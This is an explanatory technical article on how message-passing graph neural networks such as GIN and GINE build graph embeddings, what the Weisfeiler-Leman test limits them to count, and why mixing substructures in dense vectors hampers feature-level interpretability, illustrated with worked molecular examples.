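# Why graph neural networks entangle substructures in dense embeddings, and what that costs for feature-level interpretability

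## How does a message-passing network turn a graph into a vector?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of objects and the links between them. Chemists use these networks to predict whether a molecule is toxic, and engineers use them to approximate how power flows through an electricity grid. Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Every object starts with a short list of numbers, and in each round the network combines each object's list with the lists of the objects linked to it. After a few rounds, the network merges all the lists into one, and a small predictor turns that list into an answer.

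The network's predictions are often accurate, but it is harder to tell what they are based on. A chemist might want to know how much a nitro group raised the predicted toxicity, but the graph's vector holds a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, and usually no single one represents a nitro group. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) attribute this to the mixing of signals during message passing and the poor match between a network's internal channels and human concepts. The mixing uses simple arithmetic, mostly addition.

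### A molecule as a labelled graph

*Path-Based Gradient Boosting for Graph-Level Prediction* (Meggio, Pensar and De Bin, 2026) defines a labelled graph as a triple (V, E, L), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges between them, and L gives each node a label from a finite list. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds and the labels are element symbols. Chemists usually leave out the hydrogens, because the other atoms and bonds determine where they go. Propan-1-ol then becomes a chain of four nodes, C–C–C–O. Propan-2-ol (rubbing alcohol) has the same four atoms, but its oxygen is bonded to the middle carbon.

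A substructure is a part of a graph that a person can name, such as a ring, a functional group like hydroxyl (–OH), or a sequence of labelled nodes like carbon–carbon–oxygen. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes for one node or for a whole graph. It is dense when most of its entries are non-zero and none has a fixed meaning. The readout, also called pooling, combines all the node embeddings into one graph embedding, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum entry by entry. These operations give the same result regardless of node order, which matters because the atoms in a molecule have no inherent order.

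### The GIN update

The Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*. One layer of it updates every node v by the rule

h′(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) · h(v) + Σ h(u) ), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v.

Here h(v) is the node's current vector, which at the start encodes only its label, and h′(v) is the new one. The sum adds up the neighbours' current vectors. The number ε sets how much weight the node's own vector gets relative to those of its neighbours; the designer can fix it or have it learned during training. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that usually has two layers. It multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants (biases), replaces every negative number with zero (an operation called ReLU), then multiplies by a second matrix and adds biases again.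 Within each layer of the graph network, all nodes update at once and share one MLP. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own MLP.

*XIMP* (2026), a paper on predicting molecular properties, gives the same rule for all nodes at once as MLP((A + (1 + ε)I)X). The rows of X are the node vectors, A is a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours, and I is the identity matrix. Everything a layer does before its MLP is therefore linear.

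Each layer extends a node's reach by one edge, so after k layers a node's vector depends on everything within k edges of it. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) write in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* that most graph networks have only two to five layers.

### One layer by hand

In this example, carbon starts as (1,0) and oxygen as (0,1), ε is 0, and the MLP returns its input unchanged. Each atom's new vector is its own vector plus those of its neighbours. The first entry, c, counts the carbons among the atom and its neighbours, and the second, o, counts the oxygens. The last column of the table shows the output of one extra unit, ReLU(c + o − 3), for each new vector.

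| Molecule | Atom | Own vector + neighbours | New vector (c, o) | ReLU(c + o − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propan-1-ol | end carbon | (1,0) + (1,0) | (2,0) | 0 |
| | middle carbon | (1,0) + (1,0) + (1,0) | (3,0) | 0 |
| | carbon bonded to oxygen | (1,0) + (1,0) + (0,1) | (2,1) | 0 |
| | oxygen | (0,1) + (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 |
| | **sum over atoms** | | **(8,2)** | **0** |
| Propan-2-ol | first end carbon | (1,0) + (1,0) | (2,0) | 0 |
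| | middle carbon | (1,0) + (1,0) + (1,0) + (0,1) | (3,1) | 1 |
| | second end carbon | (1,0) + (1,0) | (2,0) | 0 |
| | oxygen | (0,1) + (1,0) | (1,1) | 0 |
| | **sum over atoms** | | **(8,2)** | **1** |

The node vectors of the two alcohols differ, but a sum readout gives (8,2) for both. With an identity MLP, the sum counts each atom once for itself and once for each of its neighbours. The carbons of propan-1-ol have one, two and two neighbours, so they contribute 2 + 3 + 3. Those of propan-2-ol have one, three and one, so they contribute 2 + 4 + 2. The readout keeps only the total, which is 8 in both cases. A mean readout also gives both molecules the same vector, because each has four heavy atoms.

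The extra unit separates the two molecules. Since c + o equals one plus the number of neighbours, ReLU(c + o − 3) is zero for any atom with two neighbours or fewer. Only the branched carbon of propan-2-ol gives a positive value, so the sum over atoms is 1 for propan-2-ol and 0 for the other molecule. Without the bias of −3, the unit would just compute c + o, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, and both molecules would score 10. Xu and colleagues prove a related general result, that some pairs of different neighbourhoods produce identical outputs in every network that applies a single bias-free ReLU layer to each vector before adding. That is one of their reasons for giving GIN a full MLP.

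Setting ε = 0 can also make different atoms indistinguishable. In methanol, where one carbon is bonded to one oxygen, both atoms receive the vector (1, 1), because an atom's own label counts the same as a neighbour's. With ε = 0.5, the carbon would get (1.5, 1) and the oxygen (1, 1.5). This hardly mattered in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, where networks with ε fixed at 0 fitted the training data as well as networks that learned ε, and did slightly better on new graphs.

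### Why GIN adds where other networks average

A node's neighbours form a multiset, an unordered collection in which the same item can appear more than once. If their vectors have one entry per label, the sum records exactly how many neighbours have each label. A mean records only the proportions of the labels, and a maximum records only which labels are present. If the first layer had averaged each atom's vector with those of its neighbours, the end carbon and the middle carbon of propan-1-ol would both have received (1,0), which doesn't show how many neighbours each has. In a molecule made only of carbon, every atom would keep the vector (1,0) no matter how many times this averaging was repeated.

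Xu and colleagues prove that if labels come from a countable list and neighbourhoods have a bounded size, the labels can be encoded as vectors so that every distinct multiset has a distinct sum. For example, if no atom has more than nine neighbours, and carbon is 1, oxygen 10 and nitrogen 100, then a total of 12 can only mean two carbons and one oxygen. They use this property to show that GIN, with enough layers and a suitable readout, separates any two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can separate. This test is a classical procedure that repeatedly recolours nodes by their neighbours' colours, and no network of this kind can separate graphs that the test cannot.

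The toy code stores the counts of three elements in one number without losing information, but no coordinate holds the oxygen count alone, which matters more for interpretation than for accuracy. Someone who sees the number 12 can read the oxygen count from its tens digit only if they know the code. The theorem guarantees that different neighbourhoods get different vectors, but it doesn't specify where in the vector they differ.

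Two other common architectures weight the neighbours' vectors instead of simply adding them. A graph convolutional network (GCN) multiplies each incoming vector by 1/√(d(u)·d(v)), where d counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself, so that nodes with many neighbours do not dominate the update. Xu and colleagues simplify this to a mean. A graph attention network (GAT), as described in *SiGMA* (Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber, 2025), takes a weighted average, computing each weight from the vectors at the two ends of an edge.

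How much the choice between summing and averaging matters depends on the node labels. Xu and colleagues tested the case where it should matter most, using graphs of Reddit discussions in which every node started with the same number. On the two-class version, GIN reached 92.4% accuracy while the averaging network stayed at chance, 50.0%. Adding each node's number of neighbours as an input raised the averaging network only to 71.2%. The gap was smaller on molecules, whose atoms carry labels. GIN led by 89.4% to 83.5% on MUTAG, a set of 188 compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations, and trailed by 64.6% to 66.6% on PTC, a set of 344 compounds. The spread across test folds was around six or seven points in each case, so neither difference is strong evidence. Averaging also separates the two propanols, which the linear sum failed to do. With an identity MLP and a sum readout, it gives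 roughly (3.17, 0.83) and (3.25, 0.75). The argument for summing concerns what a network can represent in principle, and averaging can still separate particular pairs that a given sum does not.

Later work fits that reading. Pellegrin and colleagues trained networks repeatedly to see which update rule did best on each graph. In MUTAG, GIN did best on 40.3% of the graphs, GCN on 29.2%, and GatedGCN, a relative of GCN with a learned gate on every edge, on the remaining 30.5%. In a set of proteins, GCN did best on about half. These simple networks are also still competitive. Luo and colleagues added six standard techniques to GCN, GIN and GatedGCN, and the enhanced networks ranked in the top three against newer graph transformers on all 14 graph-level datasets they tried, and first on eight.

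### Adding the bonds: GINE

GIN as written ignores edge features, so it cannot use the difference between a single and a double bond. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the variant now known as GINE. They describe each bond by its type (single, double, triple or aromatic) and direction, turn that description into a learned vector e(u,v), and add it in:

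h′(v) = ReLU( MLP( Σ h(u) + Σ e(u,v) ) ), where both sums run over the neighbours of v and v itself.

Counting v as its own neighbour corresponds to setting ε = 0, and the extra edge from v to itself has its own category. The last layer omits the outer ReLU. In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) use this formulation for power grids, where the nodes are buses and the edges are transmission lines, and rely on its aggregation step being linear.

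Software libraries offer a slightly different rule under the same name. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GINEConv*, part of a widely used open-source library, computes

h′(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) · h(v) + Σ ReLU( h(u) + e(u,v) ) ), where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v.

The ReLU now acts on each neighbour together with its bond, before the addition. Only this order lets the sum depend on which neighbour is attached by which bond. *GNN-FiLM* (2019) states more generally that the function inside the sum has to depend on the edge type, because otherwise swapping the types of two edges that meet at a node doesn't change that node's sum.

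In formamide, for example, the carbon has a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen (O=C–N), and in a rarer form of the molecule the two bonds trade places (O–C=N). Suppose each atom and bond has a one-entry vector, with oxygen 1, nitrogen 0, a double bond −1 and a single bond 0. In the purely additive version of Hu and colleagues, the carbon's neighbours and bonds add up to 0 in both forms. In the library version, the carbon receives ReLU(1 − 1) + ReLU(0 + 0) = 0 in the first form and ReLU(1 + 0) + ReLU(0 − 1) = 1 in the second. The additive version can still recover the distinction one layer later, when the carbon receives vectors from the oxygen and the nitrogen that already include their own bonds. But the carbon's first-layer vector combines an oxygen, a nitrogen, a single bond and a double bond without recording which bond belongs to which atom.

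Trained networks also start from less readable vectors than (1,0) and (0,1). Hu and colleagues give every atomic number a learned vector of 300 entries and add a second one for chirality, the atom's handedness. "Carbon" is therefore a pattern across 300 numbers before any message passing. After the last layer, they average the node vectors into a graph embedding of 300 entries, which a linear model uses to make the prediction. Xu and colleagues instead apply the readout after every layer, using sums for molecules and proteins and means for social networks, and join the results end to end. A mean readout discards size, so two unconnected copies of a molecule get the same vector as one copy.

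### What feature-level interpretability would require

Feature-level interpretability is the ability to list the features a model uses and state what each contributes to its predictions. The simplest model with this property counts each substructure, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds the results. Chemists have estimated boiling points this way for decades. One standard scheme starts at 198.2 kelvins and adds a fixed amount for every group in the molecule.

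| Substructure | Weight (K) | Count in propan-1-ol | Count in propan-2-ol |
|---|---|---|---|
| –CH₃ | 23.58 | 1 | 2 |
| –CH₂– | 22.88 | 2 | 0 |
| >CH– | 21.74 | 0 | 1 |
| –OH | 92.88 | 1 | 1 |
| **Estimate (K)** | | **360.4** | **360.0** |

The table shows how the model reaches each estimate. The hydroxyl group contributes 92.88 K in both molecules, and the estimates differ by 0.44 K because one molecule has two –CH₂– groups where the other has an extra –CH₃ and a >CH–. The real liquids boil about 15 K apart, so the model misses most of the difference between them even though it is easy to read.

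The one-unit network from the propanol example is nearly as easy to read, because its formula shows that its single number is the sum, over all atoms, of the neighbours each atom has beyond two. This number picks out the secondary alcohol of the pair, but it does not mean "secondary alcohol", because it is also 1 for 2-methylpropane, which has a branched carbon and no oxygen. A score of 2 can come from one carbon with four neighbours, as in 2,2-dimethylpropane, or from two carbons with three neighbours each, as in 2,3-dimethylbutane. A person can trace this ambiguity by hand here, but in a trained network dozens of units respond to overlapping sets of atoms, later layers combine their outputs, and training sets all the thresholds.

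Meggio and colleagues propose PathBoost, which predicts from explicit counts of labelled paths, and compare it with a GINE that has one to five layers, 32, 64 or 128 hidden units, a mean readout and a two-layer MLP classifier. They argue that GINE lacks the feature-level interpretability of path-based methods because its learned representations "entangle graph substructures within dense vector spaces". Here, entanglement means that nobody can separate the contributions of different substructures by reading the coordinates of the embedding.

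The statement claims that substructures share the vector's coordinates and that, as a result, a list of features and their contributions is unavailable. Meggio and colleagues support this with two citations but no measurement of their own. They also write that GINE does not "natively" provide such a list, which leaves open whether a separate tool could recover one from the finished vector.

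## Which substructures can the vector register at all?

To say that an embedding contains a substructure can mean several things. The substructure may register, meaning adding or removing it changes the vector. It may be decodable, meaning the vector determines how many copies of the substructure the graph has. Or it may be readable, meaning a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, gives that number.

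The propanols show that a substructure can register without being decodable. With the identity MLP and a sum readout, removing a methyl group from propan-1-ol leaves ethanol and changes the vector from (8,2) to (5,2), so methyl groups register. But propan-2-ol, which has two methyl groups instead of one, also gets (8,2), so the vector doesn't determine the number of methyl groups. A better MLP can distinguish the two propanols, but no MLP can distinguish some other pairs of molecules. A procedure called colour refinement identifies those pairs.

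### Colour refinement

Colour refinement is also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, trace it back at least to a 1965 paper by Morgan, who wanted a unique description for every chemical structure. To compare two graphs, as Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, lays out, one proceeds as follows:

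1. Give every node a colour that stands for its label.
2. Count the nodes of each colour in both graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs are different, and the test ends.
3. Give every node a new colour that stands for its old colour together with the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both parts match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round no longer splits any colour. If the counts still agree, the graphs may be the same or may not.

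Both propanols start with three carbons and one oxygen. The test separates them after one round because propan-1-ol has one carbon whose only neighbour is another carbon, and propan-2-ol has two.

No message-passing network can separate two graphs that this test cannot. Xu and colleagues prove this round by round. Nodes with the same label start with the same vector. If two nodes share a colour after the next round, their previous colours matched, as did the multisets of their neighbours' colours. The network therefore applies the same function to the same inputs for both nodes, and they get the same vector again. If two graphs have equal colour counts, the readout receives identical collections of vectors, whatever the weights, width or number of layers. The argument also holds for GINE if each neighbour's colour is paired with its bond type.

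To match the test, Xu and colleagues require enough layers, a countable set of labels, and injective functions at three steps: combining the neighbours, merging the result with the node's own vector, and the readout. An injective function never gives the same output for different inputs. GIN can meet these conditions with suitable weights and a suitable ε, such as an irrational number, but training doesn't enforce them. The mean readout that Meggio and colleagues use in their GINE isn't injective, because it discards the graph's size.

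### A tree of walks

A node's embedding after k layers summarizes slightly less than everything within k edges, although people often describe it as a summary of everything in that range. *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (Dell, Grohe and Rattan, 2018) shows that a node's colour corresponds to a tree built by following all walks from the node at once without keeping track of visited nodes.

If the oxygen of propan-1-ol is the root, its only child is the carbon next to it. That carbon has two children, the middle carbon and the oxygen again. The repeated oxygen is a new node in the tree, and nothing marks it as the same atom as the root. After five rounds, the bottom level of the tree has eight nodes, although the molecule has only four non-hydrogen atoms.

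A subgraph would also show where branches meet again to form a ring. In the tree, branches never meet, so a walk around a ring continues downwards through what look like new atoms. Peltonen, Bilgi and Atasu (2026), in *Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, give the same explanation in terms of messages: a node adds up what arrives from its neighbours and has no record of where the information started, so it can't identify the part it sent itself.

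### Two pairs that no weights can separate

*Directional Message Passing for Molecular Graphs* (2020) uses the standard example in chemical form, comparing one molecule of cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, with two molecules of cyclopropane, a ring of three. All the atoms start with the same colour, and they keep it because every carbon in either graph has exactly two carbon neighbours. In a GIN with an identity MLP and ε = 0, each atom's number goes from 1 to 3 to 9, and the sum over atoms goes from 6 to 18 to 54 in both graphs. A different MLP would change these numbers, but in the same way for every atom.

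A dataset of single molecules would never contain two separate cyclopropanes as one entry. Sato's pair, dodecahedrane and decaprismane, avoids this problem because each is a single molecule. Both are cages with the formula C₂₀H₂₀ in which every carbon has three carbon neighbours, but dodecahedrane's faces are pentagons, while decaprismane has square faces and two ten-sided ones.

The test can fail to distinguish two molecules even when their atoms don't all look alike. Decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbons. Decalin consists of two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. In both molecules, the first round separates the two carbons with three neighbours (colour A) from the other eight. The second round splits those eight into carbons next to an A (colour B) and carbons further away (colour C), and the third changes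 nothing.

| Colour | Colours of its neighbours | Atoms in decalin | Atoms in bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, B | 2, at the ends of the shared bond | 2, at the ends of the linking bond |
| B | A, C | 4 | 4 |
| C | B, C | 4 | 4 |

A walk around a ring from an A passes through B, C, C and B, then reaches an A. In bicyclopentyl, this is the starting atom, so the ring has five members. In decalin, it is the other A, and one more step back to the starting atom closes a ring of six. The tree has an A at that position for both molecules.

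The vector can still register the number of rings. In a connected molecule, the number of independent rings equals bonds minus atoms plus one, and a network with a sum readout can supply both totals. Decalin and bicyclopentyl each have 11 bonds and 10 atoms, which gives two rings. The network can't determine how large the rings in this pair are or whether they share a bond.

### What message passing can count

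Dell and colleagues turn the tree picture into an exact criterion by proving that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs if and only if every tree has the same number of homomorphisms to each graph. A homomorphism from a tree to a graph maps each tree node to a graph node so that neighbours map to neighbours. Two tree nodes may map to the same graph node.

The homomorphisms from a chain of four nodes are the walks with three steps. Cyclohexane has 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 of them, and so do the two cyclopropanes together. In both graphs, 36 of the 48 double back at some point and 12 keep going in one direction. In cyclohexane, those 12 walks trace the ring's six paths of four different atoms, each in both directions. In cyclopropane, the third step leads back to the start, so the two cyclopropanes have no such paths despite having the same number of walks as cyclohexane. Branching trees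 add information beyond walks, and Dell and colleagues give two graphs that have equal numbers of walks of every length but that colour refinement separates.

*Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives a rule linking homomorphisms to ordinary counts. A model can count a pattern if and only if it can count homomorphisms from every graph made by merging some of the pattern's non-adjacent nodes. For standard message passing, these graphs must all be trees or collections of separate trees. A star, which is one centre with any number of arms, meets this condition because merging arms only gives a smaller star. A chain of four nodes fails because merging its two ends gives a triangle. Any pattern that contains a ring also fails.

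For graphs without labels, Arvind and colleagues had already worked out the complete list of patterns that 1-WL can count. Ignoring isolated nodes, these are stars and pairs of separate edges. The number of stars with s arms depends only on how many neighbours each node has, because it is the sum, over all nodes, of the ways to choose s of that node's neighbours. Arvind and colleagues also identified the patterns that 1-WL can detect, meaning that it can tell whether a graph contains any copy. This adds only three patterns, all made of short separate chains, so none contains a ring.

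*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) proves that message passing can count stars, even when nodes and edges carry labels. It also proves that for every connected pattern of three or more nodes, some pair of graphs differs in the number of induced copies but gets identical embeddings from every message-passing network. A copy is induced if the graph has no edges among the copy's nodes beyond those in the pattern. For example, cyclohexane contains six chains of three carbons, as do the two cyclopropanes together. All six are induced in cyclohexane, but none are in the cyclopropanes, because a third bond joins the ends of each chain.

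Message passing can still count many functional groups, because they are stars. A nitro group is a nitrogen with two oxygens and a carbon around it, and a carboxyl group is a carbon with two oxygens. The distinction between induced and ordinary copies rarely matters for these groups, since a bond between the two oxygens would be unusual. Labels also relax the limit on chains, because only nodes with the same label can merge. Message passing can count the labelled path carbon–carbon–carbon–oxygen, whose ends can't merge, but not carbon–carbon–carbon–carbon. In general, it still can't count benzene rings or any other rings of a given size.

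### Does the limit matter for real molecules?

The qualifier "as a general matter" is important because Chen and colleagues define counting over all graphs. A network fails to count a pattern if even one pair of graphs has different counts but the same embedding. Such pairs are scarce in molecular datasets. In *Reconstruction for Powerful Graph Representations* (2021), 1-WL separated 100.00% of the pairs of different graphs in ZINC, a set of drug-like molecules, and more than 99.99% in several other datasets, even with atom and bond types removed. With those types included, 1-WL distinguishes all 232,191 molecules in another collection, MOSES, according to *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output* (2026), a paper on quantum encodings of molecules. However, its search of all graphs with at most seven atoms found six pairs of chemically plausible molecules that 1-WL cannot distinguish.

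The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists properties that depend on counting rings among the tasks where limited expressive power holds networks back, and adding ring features has produced large gains in experiments. One would expect little benefit from these features on a dataset where every molecule has its own colour counts, because those counts already determine everything about the molecule, including its ring sizes.

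In the cleanest of these experiments, Marey and Laclau (2026, *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks*) trained one message-passing architecture on 10,000 ZINC molecules to predict a solubility-based score. They always included bond types as input and varied only the ring information attached to each bond.

| Ring information on each bond | Mean absolute error on new molecules |
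|---|---|
| none | 0.204 |
| number of rings of 3 and 4 atoms through the bond | 0.202 |
| number of rings of each size from 3 to 6 | 0.115 |
| number of rings of each size from 3 to 8 | 0.101 |
| size of the smallest ring through the bond, number of such rings, and a flag for bonds in no ring | 0.093 |

Counting rings of three and four atoms does not help here, because the rings in drug-like molecules mostly have five or six. In the last row, using three numbers per bond more than halves the error. These numbers would also distinguish decalin, where the smallest ring through every bond has six atoms, from bicyclopentyl, where ten bonds lie in five-atom rings and the linking bond lies in none.

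1-WL separates essentially all pairs of molecules in ZINC, so the gain is hard to attribute to molecules that the plain network could not tell apart. More likely, the added features help because they supply the ring information directly. Without them, the network would have to learn from 10,000 examples which combinations of trees go with which ring sizes, then apply that to new molecules. The network's four layers may also be too few to reach the colours that the full test reaches. Marey and Laclau leave the mechanism open, and their evidence comes from a single dataset whose target includes a term for rings. However, a regression on the ring features alone explains only about 26% of the variation in the target.

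They also tested the networks on BREC, where the theoretical limit does affect the results. BREC is a benchmark of 400 pairs of graphs built so that 1-WL cannot tell the two graphs in a pair apart. GIN separated none of the pairs, and the network with the new ring features separated 194. In 90 of the pairs, every edge of both graphs has the same ring features, so the features don't help tell the graphs apart. The network failed on all 90, as Marey and Laclau had proved it must.

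Peltonen and colleagues get ring information out of message passing itself by giving each node a random starting value of +1 or −1. If the nodes add up their neighbours' values for three rounds, an atom in cyclopropane ends up with 2 times its own starting value plus 3 times that of each of the other two atoms. An atom in cyclohexane ends up with 3 times the starting value of each neighbour plus 2 times that of the atom opposite, and none of its own. If all starting values are 1, both totals are 8, so they don't distinguish the two rings. With random signs, multiplying the total by the atom's own starting value makes the other atoms' contributions cancel on average, leaving 2 in cyclopropane and 0 in cyclohexane. The 2 is the number of three-step walks that return to the atom, one in each direction around the triangle.

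The estimate from one set of random signs has a standard deviation of 4.2 in cyclopropane and 4.7 in cyclohexane, so bringing the error below half a walk takes about a hundred sets. Closed walks would also separate the second pair, since bicyclopentyl has 20 closed walks of five steps, ten for each ring, and decalin has none because all its rings have an even number of atoms.

### Why registering is not reading

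All the results so far concern whether two vectors differ, not how easily a person could read the difference. A difference can exist and still be hard to read, as in the toy code that packed element counts into the digits of one number. The proof by Xu and colleagues uses the same idea with fractions. If carbon is 0.1 and oxygen is 0.01, three carbons and an oxygen add up to 0.31, and the digits give both counts as long as each count stays below ten.

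The oxygen count is fully decodable from this number, but no weighted rule can extract it. As the number rises from 0.30 to 0.39, the oxygen count climbs from zero to nine, then drops back to zero at 0.40, and a straight line can't follow that sawtooth. A small ReLU network could, but its output would have to bend 18 times between 0.00 and 0.99, twice for each drop. The vector (3,1) holds the same information and is equally good by the standard of 1-WL, but its second entry is the oxygen count itself.

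Trained networks have hundreds of entries and need not use anything like this code. A single entry could encode only about seven labels this way, because an ordinary 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. Only measurements on trained networks can show which weights training finds and whether the result looks more like 0.31 or more like (3,1).

The Weisfeiler-Leman subtree kernel, a classical method, shows that a readable vector is feasible. It runs colour refinement for a few rounds and gives each colour its own coordinate, which holds the number of nodes with that colour. For decalin, the coordinates added in the second round are 2, 4 and 4. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a classifier on these counts was more accurate than GIN on NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds screened against tumour cells (86.0% vs 82.7%), about as accurate on MUTAG (90.4% vs 89.4%), and less accurate on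 PTC (59.9% vs 64.6%).

The drawback is that every tree becomes a feature unrelated to all others. Two trees that differ in one distant atom get separate coordinates, so what a classifier learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. According to Xu and colleagues, an advantage of GIN is that it can learn to give similar trees similar vectors in a low-dimensional space. This requires different substructures to share coordinates.

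## How does message passing mix substructures together?

Without its nonlinear steps, a GIN only adds and rescales vectors, so one can write down exactly what ends up in each coordinate. In the matrix notation from earlier, X holds the atoms' starting vectors and A, the adjacency matrix, marks which atoms are neighbours. One linear layer with ε = 0 turns X into (I + A)X, and a second layer gives

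(I + A)²X = X + 2AX + A²X.

### Powers of the adjacency matrix count walks

The entry of A² for two atoms is the number of two-step walks between them. In propan-1-ol, the entry for the pair formed by the end carbon and the carbon next to the oxygen is 1, because one walk connects them through the middle carbon. The middle carbon's entry with itself is 2, because a walk can go to either neighbour and come back. In general, Aᵏ counts k-step walks, and AᵏX lists, for each atom, how many of those walks end at atoms of each element. Three layers give X + 3AX + 3A²X + A³X.

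Learned weights don't undo this mixing. Pertl and colleagues approximate a message-passing network without nonlinearities as a sum of terms AᵏXΘₖ, where the matrix Θₖ determines how node features reached by k-step walks spread across the embedding's coordinates. In a linear GIN, the neighbour sums multiply X from the left and the weights multiply it from the right, which gives (I + A)ᴸXW after L layers. Every Θₖ is therefore a scalar multiple of W, so an oxygen one step away and an oxygen two steps away push an atom's vector in the same direction by different amounts.

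### The propanols after two layers

As before, carbon starts as (1,0), oxygen as (0,1), and the readout is a sum. The table gives the number of walks of zero, one and two steps that end at each element. Two layers add these numbers with weights 1, 2 and 1.

| Molecule | Walks ending at carbon (0, 1, 2 steps) | Walks ending at oxygen (0, 1, 2 steps) | Graph vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propan-1-ol | 3, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 2 | (21, 5) |
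| Propan-2-ol | 3, 5, 9 | 1, 1, 3 | (22, 6) |
| Propane | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | (17, 0) |
| Butane | 4, 6, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | (26, 0) |
| tert-Butanol | 4, 7, 16 | 1, 1, 4 | (34, 7) |
| Dimethyl ether | 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2 | (10, 7) |

For propan-1-ol, the first entry is 21 = 3 + 2 × 5 + 8. One linear layer gave both propanols (8,2), but two layers separate them because they have different numbers of two-step walks.

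Neither coordinate is specific to the hydroxyl group. Adding a hydroxyl to the end of propane changes (17,0) to (21,5). The carbon entry rises by 4, although no carbon was added, because it now includes walks that start at or pass through the oxygen and end at a carbon. On the middle carbon, the same group adds (5,6) instead of (4,5). Adding a methyl group to the end of propane adds (9,0), and the cosine between (9,0) and (4,5) is 0.62, where 0 would mean that the two changes point in unrelated directions. The oxygen entry doesn't identify a hydroxyl either, since it is 7 for both tert-butanol, an alcohol, and dimethyl ether, which has no hydroxyl.

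No weighted sum of the two entries, with or without a constant, can count hydroxyl groups either. It would have to be 0 for both propane and butane, which forces the constant and the weight on the carbon entry to be zero. To count one hydroxyl group in each propanol, the oxygen entry would then need a weight of 1/5 for one and 1/6 for the other. More coordinates would not help here, because a wider weight matrix would only produce more weighted sums of the same two totals.

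Trained networks can stay close to this linear picture. In *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2023) trained GINs with ε = 0 on protein graphs and on graphs of film collaborations, giving every node the same starting number. Across pairs of nodes, the distance between third-layer vectors had a correlation of 0.99 with the difference in the number of three-step walks. When they deleted a node, a nearby node's vector moved by an amount that closely tracked how many walks that nearby node had lost. Molecules are a harder case because their atoms start with different labels, and the paper's theory covers labelled nodes only if all the starting vectors point in the same direction.

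### Substructures share short walks

A step from a carbon to an oxygen contributes the same amount in an alcohol, an ether, an ester or an acid. Longer patterns also contain shorter ones. For example, every molecule with the labelled path carbon–carbon–carbon–oxygen has the paths carbon–carbon–oxygen and carbon–oxygen, so the longest path never contributes without the other two.

Rings also share their short walks, including closed walks, which return to their starting atom. An atom in cyclopentane has two closed walks of two steps, none of three and six of four, and so does an atom in cyclohexane. The counts first differ at five steps, where the smaller ring has two and the larger has none. Pertl and colleagues use this to explain why, in networks they trained to recognise rings, the directions for rings of similar size often lay close together. Their argument leaves out the nonlinearities,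 and it can't fully explain how those networks found hexagons. The networks had three layers, so in this linear account no walk longer than three steps reaches a node, and a hexagon detector has to rely on shorter walks that happen to accompany hexagons.

### Repeated sums lose the sender

After two linear layers, the end carbon of propan-1-ol has the vector (5,0). Two of those five units come from the atom's own label, two from the middle carbon and one from the carbon next to the oxygen, but the vector contains only their total.

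*Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tumours, where the nodes are cells and biologists want to know which neighbour changed a cell's gene activity. In the second layer of a network, the message from cell j to cell i includes what j received from its own neighbours. Part of j's apparent influence on i therefore comes from a third cell, which may also reach i through other intermediate cells. In the linear case, each entry of Aᴸ combines all the L-step routes between two cells into a single number.

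Message passing can give the same result for several routes from one sender as for single routes from several senders. Oxetane is a ring of three carbons and one oxygen, so messages from the oxygen reach the opposite carbon by two routes, one around each side. In propane-1,3-diol (HO–CH₂–CH₂–CH₂–OH), the middle carbon receives messages from two separate oxygens by one route each. Both carbons get the vector (7,2) after two linear layers. A nonlinear two-layer GIN also gives them identical embeddings, whatever its weights, because the trees of walks from the two atoms match down to the second level. A third layer could separate them, since the oxygen in the ring has two neighbours and each hydroxyl oxygen has one.

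A later layer can also erase a difference that an earlier one recorded. If every atom starts with the number 1, the oxygens of tert-butanol and dimethyl ether have the values 2 and 3 after one layer, but both are 7 after the next. Nikolentzos and colleagues show that when the MLPs have no biases, no choice of weights in the later layer can give such nodes different values. Networks that pass every layer's output to the readout, as Xu and colleagues' GIN does, still have the earlier values.

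### The MLP makes contributions joint

So far each walk has added a fixed amount, so a person who knew all the walks could at least divide the total among them. A nonlinear function applied after the sum takes that away. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with squaring. If two neighbours send the messages m₁ and m₂, the result is

(m₁ + m₂)² = m₁² + m₂² + 2m₁m₂,

and the last term belongs to neither neighbour alone.

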